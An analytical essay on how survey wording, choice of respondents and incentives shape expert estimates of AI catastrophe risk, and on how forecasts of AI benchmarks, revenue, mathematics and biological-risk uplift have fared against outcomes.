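A deadline for the expert is different from a belief that advanced AI will arrive soon, although people describe both as a shortage of time. Suppose two experts each think that advanced AI, once it exists, has a 10% chance of quickly causing a catastrophe. One gives an 80% chance that it will exist by 2030, and the other gives 5%. Their estimates of a catastrophe by about 2030 should be 8% and 0.5%, even if both have a year to think. If a survey gave them only five minutes each, their answers might still differ sixteenfold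 because of their timelines, not because they were rushed.

Beliefs about timing can still create deadlines. A government that expects a rival to build powerful AI first may feel it can't wait for another round of tests. Condon reports that when OpenAI paused in September, President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. If little time remains, that may be a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't make a hurried estimate more accurate.

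## How wording and choice of experts change estimates of AI catastrophe

An expert's answer also depends on the wording of the question, and a survey's result depends on which experts reply. In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts tested the effect of wording. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers often assigned people at random to different versions of a question. Random groups of that size should hold much the same views, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

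### Four questions about extinction

Each participant received one of three questions about the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
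| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances in general, though it should not have been higher. If people lose control of an AI system and it wipes them out, an AI advance has caused extinction, and the general question also covers other dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the wording had no effect. The much smaller 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction.

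This looks like the mistake people made about Linda the bank teller. Naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, so it seems more likely. But some participants may have misread the question as "If people can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", which should get a higher estimate.

The mean was only 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps respondents thought that almost all the risk lies in the next century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit. Each person saw only one version, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

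Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, compared with means of 14% to 19% for the same people on the extinction questions. The assumption and the broader category should, if anything, have raised their estimates. Having to divide 100% among outcomes may have discouraged people from putting half or more of it on the worst one.

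Even when the wording is the same, the headline estimate depends on how an analyst summarises the answers. On the first question in the table, the typical researcher put the risk at one in twenty, but the average was about one in six because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares the researchers' answers with those of AI systems, reports that the middle 90% of researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

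Newspapers mostly reported the lower figure and simplified the outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some participants commented on other kinds of disaster.

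### Tasks and occupations

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will be able to replace human workers. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated the same for every occupation. In the combined forecasts, the chance reached 50% by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated.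 They may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would actually use the machines.

The researchers also varied whether they asked people for a number of years or a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers. Participants who were asked how many years it would take for the chance of automating all tasks to reach 50% gave a median answer of 20. Others estimated the chance after a fixed number of years, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years.

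These dates are too old to use as forecasts now, but they show how much an estimate of catastrophe could depend on wording. If an analyst thinks the danger begins when AI can do all human work, and wants to estimate the risk by 2100, the 2047 date implies that humanity will probably live alongside such AI for half a century before then, while the 2116 date implies that such AI probably won't exist by then. Adamczewski combined the two sets of answers, using medians, and got 2073. He also found evidence that the result for tasks had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations, so most readers will have seen only the earlier date.

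### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, who may have no particular skill at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare experts with superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their record on short-range questions. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

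Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters. Someone who quotes the tournament's estimate of "catastrophic risk" without stating the threshold could therefore be wrong by a factor of four or five.

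Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, notes that estimates of the probability of extinction ranged from zero to about 75% in nearly every group. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median, 4.75%.

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates did not converge after months of discussion. If each group had considered the other equally well informed, both should have moved towards a figure between 0.38% and 3%. The superforecasters could argue that they had the better forecasting record, and the experts that they knew more about AI. Results on the tournament's short-term questions now partly test both claims, but no result can yet show which group was right about extinction.

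### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed college graduates, and the way it asked the question changed their estimates by far more than any difference between groups of experts. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of extinction risk was about 5%. AI Impacts describes another version, in which people first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

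The examples probably acted as anchors. Even an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who had seen 10 and 45% for those who had seen 65. The chance of death by lightning is more informative than a wheel of fortune, but it could have a similar effect. Anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning has to write a number larger than 300,000.

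The response format matters too. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can go below 1% only by answering zero, so a person who considers a catastrophe unlikely but possible may settle on 1% or 5%. Asking for odds makes 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million equally easy to write. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that researchers who answered 5% meant something much smaller, even though people tend to choose round numbers and all the medians in its survey were 5% or 10%. Rounding an estimate of one in a million to a whole percentage would give 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many participants also gave much higher figures, and it is unlikely that answers of 10% and 50% were all attempts to express a tiny chance.

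These are good reasons to doubt that the median AI researcher really thinks the risk is one in a million. They are less convincing against the idea that "5%" sometimes means 1% or 2%. AI Impacts also points out that people who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave figures similar to, or somewhat higher than, those of the rest. But they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

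The lower figure isn't necessarily better either. The graduates who answered 1 in 15 million were claiming great certainty about a subject with no record of past cases and no well-tested theory, and Yudkowsky and Ord's group advise people to distrust such claims. Researchers could test which format produces more accurate answers by using both to ask about rare events with known frequencies.

### What sceptics and worriers disagree about

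The tournament covered many subjects, so participants may not have spent long enough on AI to change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and they spent eight weeks on the question.

Lohn took his two groups of forecasters from this study, which defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. By the end of the study, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%, still about 170 times the sceptics' estimate.

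Both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, and they differed surprisingly little about what would happen in the next few years. They disagreed more about how quickly such AI could transform the world, whether it would develop goals that conflict with human survival, and how much evidence anyone should demand before believing in a danger with no precedent. Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement, since the participants had read and discussed each other's arguments at length.

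The sceptics and the concerned group came much closer to agreement when the question covered the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a severe decline in human wellbeing. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their apparent disagreement therefore depended on the date and the outcome in the question. The disagreement still matters to a government planning for this century, because a measure that is worthwhile if the risk is 20% may not be if the risk is 0.12%.

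The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their medians say nothing about how common either view is among experts.

### Who answers

The choice of experts can change the estimate even when the question is nearly the same. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed attendees before the event. The attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. AI Impacts had earlier asked researchers about nearly the same outcome over the next 100 years, and their median estimate was 5%, with a mean of 14.4%.

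The two questions differed because AI Impacts asked only about AI, while the summit's figure was not limited to a stated cause. AI also advanced a great deal between the two surveys. But the fivefold difference in the medians is probably partly due to who answered. People who think AI might end humanity are much more likely than others to make a career of preventing it, and to be invited to such a summit. They may also know more about the danger. The survey can't separate these explanations, just as Field's survey couldn't show whether familiarity with safety research causes concern or results from it.

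AI Impacts tried to avoid selection bias by inviting everyone it could reach who had published at its chosen venues. It paid participants and described the subject in its invitation as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Only 15% replied, but the respondents were not mainly people alarmed about AI risk. Of the respondents asked about this, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

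Women replied to the survey at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who were undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, but their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher, so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall estimate.

The median risk was still 5% among participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Looking only at this group is the best check because it leaves out everyone who might have joined out of worry. The result is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the median.

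The mean is easier to distort than the median. About 10% of participants called the subject a particular interest of theirs. Suppose, as a deliberately extreme case, that they gave an average risk of 60% and make up only 3% of the whole field, but were much more likely to reply. The other participants must then have averaged about 11% to produce the overall mean of 16.2%, and the true mean for the field would be about 13%. The median would barely move, so who replied matters more when a report quotes the mean.

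### The statements of September 2026

Experts who volunteer their views in public are an entirely self-selected sample. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, other researchers responded with their own estimates.

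Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects many of the responses, including that of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports the estimate of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Two of the highest figures appear in Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

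| Person | Stated chance of extinction | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% is a reasonable estimate | None reported |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | None reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported second-hand) | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

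It is unclear how closely the three estimates of about 10% agree, because Hubinger's covers the next ten years, while Hinton's and Nanda's have no stated period. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, it would come to 65% over a century. But if Hubinger expects most of the danger to fall in the next ten years, his figure for the century would be much closer to 10%.

Williams's 70% estimate assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. He may hold quite different views on both points, but quoting "70%" without that condition would attribute to him a forecast he hasn't made.

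The time period attached to an estimate can also change when other people repeat it. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly, including the words "within the next decade", but then describes the estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant and added up to 10% over ten years, it would add up to only about 4% by the end of 2030.

Others did not give numbers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader could take "meaningful" to be 2% or 40%, and loss of control need not lead to extinction.

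These statements are good evidence that some senior researchers are seriously worried, but they can't show how many. Most of the people Zeteo quotes were responding to Coxon, and people who agreed with him had more reason to reply than people who thought he was exaggerating. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the view common among her peers, but her peers aren't a random sample of the industry. The replies also weren't independent judgements, because the people who wrote them had read Coxon's post and often each other's replies.

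### Incentives and inside knowledge

Shendruk argues these numbers are hunches, backed by the reputation of the people who state them rather than by data. She also thinks someone usually benefits from the hype, because talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does and from those who profit from it. A company might also gain if people believe its product is powerful enough to end the world. Safety researchers have a different interest, since their funding and standing depend partly on others taking the danger seriously.

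But employees of AI companies also have reasons to play down the risk. Many own shares, which could lose value if a frightened government restricted the technology. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible, but express fear in private. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of survival. Nobody can test that offer, but Coxon did give up his job, which is evidence that he means what he says. A sincere estimate can still be badly calibrated, however.

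If professional pressure mainly makes people understate the risk, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of 44 people, points out that three anonymous surveys before it had produced notably lower figures, so anonymity alone doesn't produce high estimates. But these surveys reached different people, so a better test would ask the same experts twice, once publicly and once anonymously.

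Some people have suspected AI Impacts of shaping its surveys to please its funders. It replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 paying participants to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. That seems a reasonable answer to a charge of deliberate distortion, but it doesn't rule out funders unintentionally influencing which questions the researchers think are worth asking. The researchers publish every question wording, so critics can look for such an influence.

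Company staff may also know things that outsiders don't, because they can see unreleased models, failed safety tests and the real state of their employers' plans. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and he is in a much better position to know that than an academic or a superforecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, go too far when they say that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge.

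Working at an AI laboratory, however, informs people about only some of what determines the chance of extinction. It gives them little special insight into whether governments will step in, how well other institutions can resist a hostile AI, or whether a system that escaped control could kill everyone. It therefore seems sensible to give more weight to their factual reports about models and safeguards than to their overall estimates of the chance of extinction.

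### The LEAP panel's scenario question

A summary of a well-chosen panel's forecasts can still mislead readers if it changes the meaning of the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists that the Forecasting Research Institute also runs. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

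According to the summary quoted in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. A reader objected in a comment that this misreported the answers. The question had asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" AI's progress.

A share of votes is different from a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and otherwise nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

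Because panellists choose the "best matching" scenario, the expected share of votes for the rapid scenario could also be well above the probability that it happens as described. If AI had done everything in that scenario except develop new cures for cancer, most panellists would probably still choose "rapid" as the closest of the three.

Some panellists may have ignored these details and given their own probability for each scenario, in which case the summary would be roughly right about what they believed. The answers alone can't show how many did so. The distinction also affects how the institute will score the forecast. If 30% of the panel chooses "rapid" at the end of 2030, an expert who predicted a share of 23% will be off by seven percentage points. To score 23% as a probability, someone would first have to decide whether the rapid scenario had happened.

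## How accurate forecasts about AI have been so far

Many people who estimate the chance of human extinction have also predicted test scores, company revenues and scientific results, and some of those outcomes are now known.

The first forecasts underestimated AI progress. *AI forecasting two years in* describes predictions of AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The actual scores were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions, which means the forecasters had thought scores that high were very unlikely. The paper's author had also underestimated progress.

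### Results from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. On four questions about what AI systems could do, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
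|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four questions were closely related, because faster progress in language models would raise the scores on all of them. The four misses are therefore weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent misses would be. If the questions had been independent, the chance of all four outcomes would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. If instead any AI good enough for olympiad gold was bound to achieve the other three results, the chance of all four was the chance of the gold medal, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Both groups clearly underestimated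 AI, but they probably made one error, about the general pace of progress, rather than four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary), a gap that could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

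Although participants underestimated progress in AI, they overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology.

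Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The rules would do badly in a year when something unprecedented happened, which is when a government would most need a warning.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but it does little to correct a mistake that the whole field is making. Suppose five people forecast scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. If the true score is 42, the median is wrong by 2 points, while the individuals are wrong by an average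 of about 12. If the true score is 90, the median and the average individual are both wrong by 50 points, because everyone guessed too low.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A later survey tested the forecasts of people who expected AI to advance quickly. The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. 421 people replied, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, analysed their answers. Some 73% of participants had professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

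The survey also invited participants to give a range with an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column of the table shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
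| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

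Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, but the most accurate one, for FrontierMath, was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors cancelled out, so the overall median was almost exactly right.

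The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a hacking test. Some participants thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores because these might attract unwelcome attention. Others expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend.

Participants also expected far too little revenue. The survey had given them an OpenAI figure from August 2024 that was already out of date, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the figure provided. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. The old figure therefore explains part of the error, but even these enthusiasts underestimated growth, which was almost fivefold in a year.

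By contrast, they overestimated public concern, expecting it to be about three times higher than it was. Some thought job losses and worries about safety would push AI up the list of national problems. People who follow AI closely may have assumed everyone else would soon do the same.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be, which then ran from low to critical. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the rating for model autonomy would do so. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was already at medium, and the median chance of a rise to high was 30%. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast has no score.)

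The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by saying 50% every time. The participants' reasons suggest that they misjudged the biological risk, though one 30% forecast that came true is little evidence of this by itself. Many argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving useful help to someone with only basic training, which participants did not expect.

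### Biased forecasts and narrow ranges

A range can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. Suppose a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, and her errors follow a bell curve. If her ranges are centred correctly but half as wide as they should be, they will contain the true value 48% of the time, and she will miss equally often on each side. If her ranges are the right width but centred one standard deviation too low, they will contain the true value 60% of the time, and in 97% of the misses it will be above the range.

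She is overconfident by the usual measure in both cases, but she should widen her ranges in the first and raise them in the second. Widening a biased range would make it contain the answer more often, but her best guess would still be just as wrong.

Across the seven questions in the AI Digest survey, 702 of the 906 ranges (77%) contained the outcome. That is close to 80%, so participants do not seem to have made their ranges much too narrow in general. On revenue, only 58% of ranges contained the outcome, mainly because most people's forecasts were centred too low. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost perfect, but nearly a quarter of the ranges still missed because some people were far too high or too low, or gave ranges that were too narrow for how far off they were.

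The 77% is weaker evidence than it looks because the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, and several of those depended on the same advances in AI. If progress had stalled in 2025, hundreds of ranges would have been wrong at the same time. Only about a third of the participants gave ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

### How the LEAP panel has done

The LEAP panel tests a broader group of experts. By November 2025, 339 of them had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer five or six questions each month. The organisers pay experts about $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster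 spends 90.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. When the organisers adjusted the weights to correct for both differences, the results barely changed.

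For many questions, panellists give three figures: a median, a low figure they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. If panellists are well calibrated, the outcome should fall between the low and high figures about half the time.

Some forecasts can already be scored. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, gives recent results for several of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

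| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | About 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
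| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Happened in 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was too low but reasonable, since the typical expert's middle 50% range ran from about 23% to 41%. The forecasts for later years were much worse. The range was 38% to 70% for 2027 and 52% to 93% for 2030, and by September 2026 the top score was already above both ranges. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the score would exceed the 2030 range a quarter of the time by the end of 2030, but much less often by 2026.

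Here the ranges were too low and too narrow. An expert who was unsure how fast AI would improve could have kept a median of 55% for 2027 and still set the upper limit near 95%. Some experts did expect rapid progress, with 23% predicting a score of at least 90% by 2030.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that panellists made their forecasts in November and December 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard section soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early. A reader commented on the post that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. One lucky answer therefore adds almost seven points, and the question counts only the best score by any model. But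 Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, so luck on one set of problems is unlikely to explain the whole error.

METR's time horizon measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds on about 80% of tasks that would take an expert three hours. When the panel's survey on this opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

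The public's forecast therefore proved too low within weeks. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts will also have been too low.

The panel underestimated some economic results too. Todd reports that most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or total employment by now.

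Panellists slightly raised their forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040 when they repeated them in the spring of 2026, about nine months after the first round. On the scale they used, 7 means the technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, as we would hope of people who had underestimated AI more.

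### Open problems in mathematics

The panel's most striking miss was about mathematical research. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem like these until about 2054.

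AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in 2026. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

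The median date was about 28 years too late, but we can't tell from it how surprised the researchers should have been, because someone who gives a 50% chance by 2054 might also give a 10% chance by 2026, or almost none. LEAP's forecasts are more informative because they include probabilities for earlier dates. In the summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

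This forecast adds to the evidence that the panel underestimated progress in mathematics, although the FrontierMath scores and the two proofs probably have much the same cause. One forecast can't show that the panel was badly calibrated. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Experts with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians would solve one of the problems within about 18 months. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. His timing was nearly right, though OpenAI solved the problem first. Todd's mistake was to expect a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding something new.

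### Forecasts of biological risk

Mistaken forecasts of AI progress matter more when experts use them to estimate a danger. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities.

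In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, a few months after the survey. AI had probably also gained a second ability, answering long questions about biological threats.

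So the experts misjudged how soon models would gain this ability, not what models could already do when they answered. They expected it to take more than five years, but it took only months and had happened by the time the study came out. By their own reasoning, the risk was then five times higher than their main estimate. They also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

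But AI can do well on a test without being much help in a laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. About five people in the internet group (6.6%) and about four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks.

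For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict these results. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

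The AI group had only about four successes, so the trial can't rule out a true success rate of about 10%, though it does rule out 27%. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine how difficult their daily work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, all forecasting the same trial, so this is weak evidence that virologists generally make worse forecasts.

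Experts in these two studies expected AI to match specialists on a test later than it did, and they overestimated how much AI would help beginners do the work. An estimate of biological risk depends on both, so raising every forecast about AI would have made the second mistake worse.

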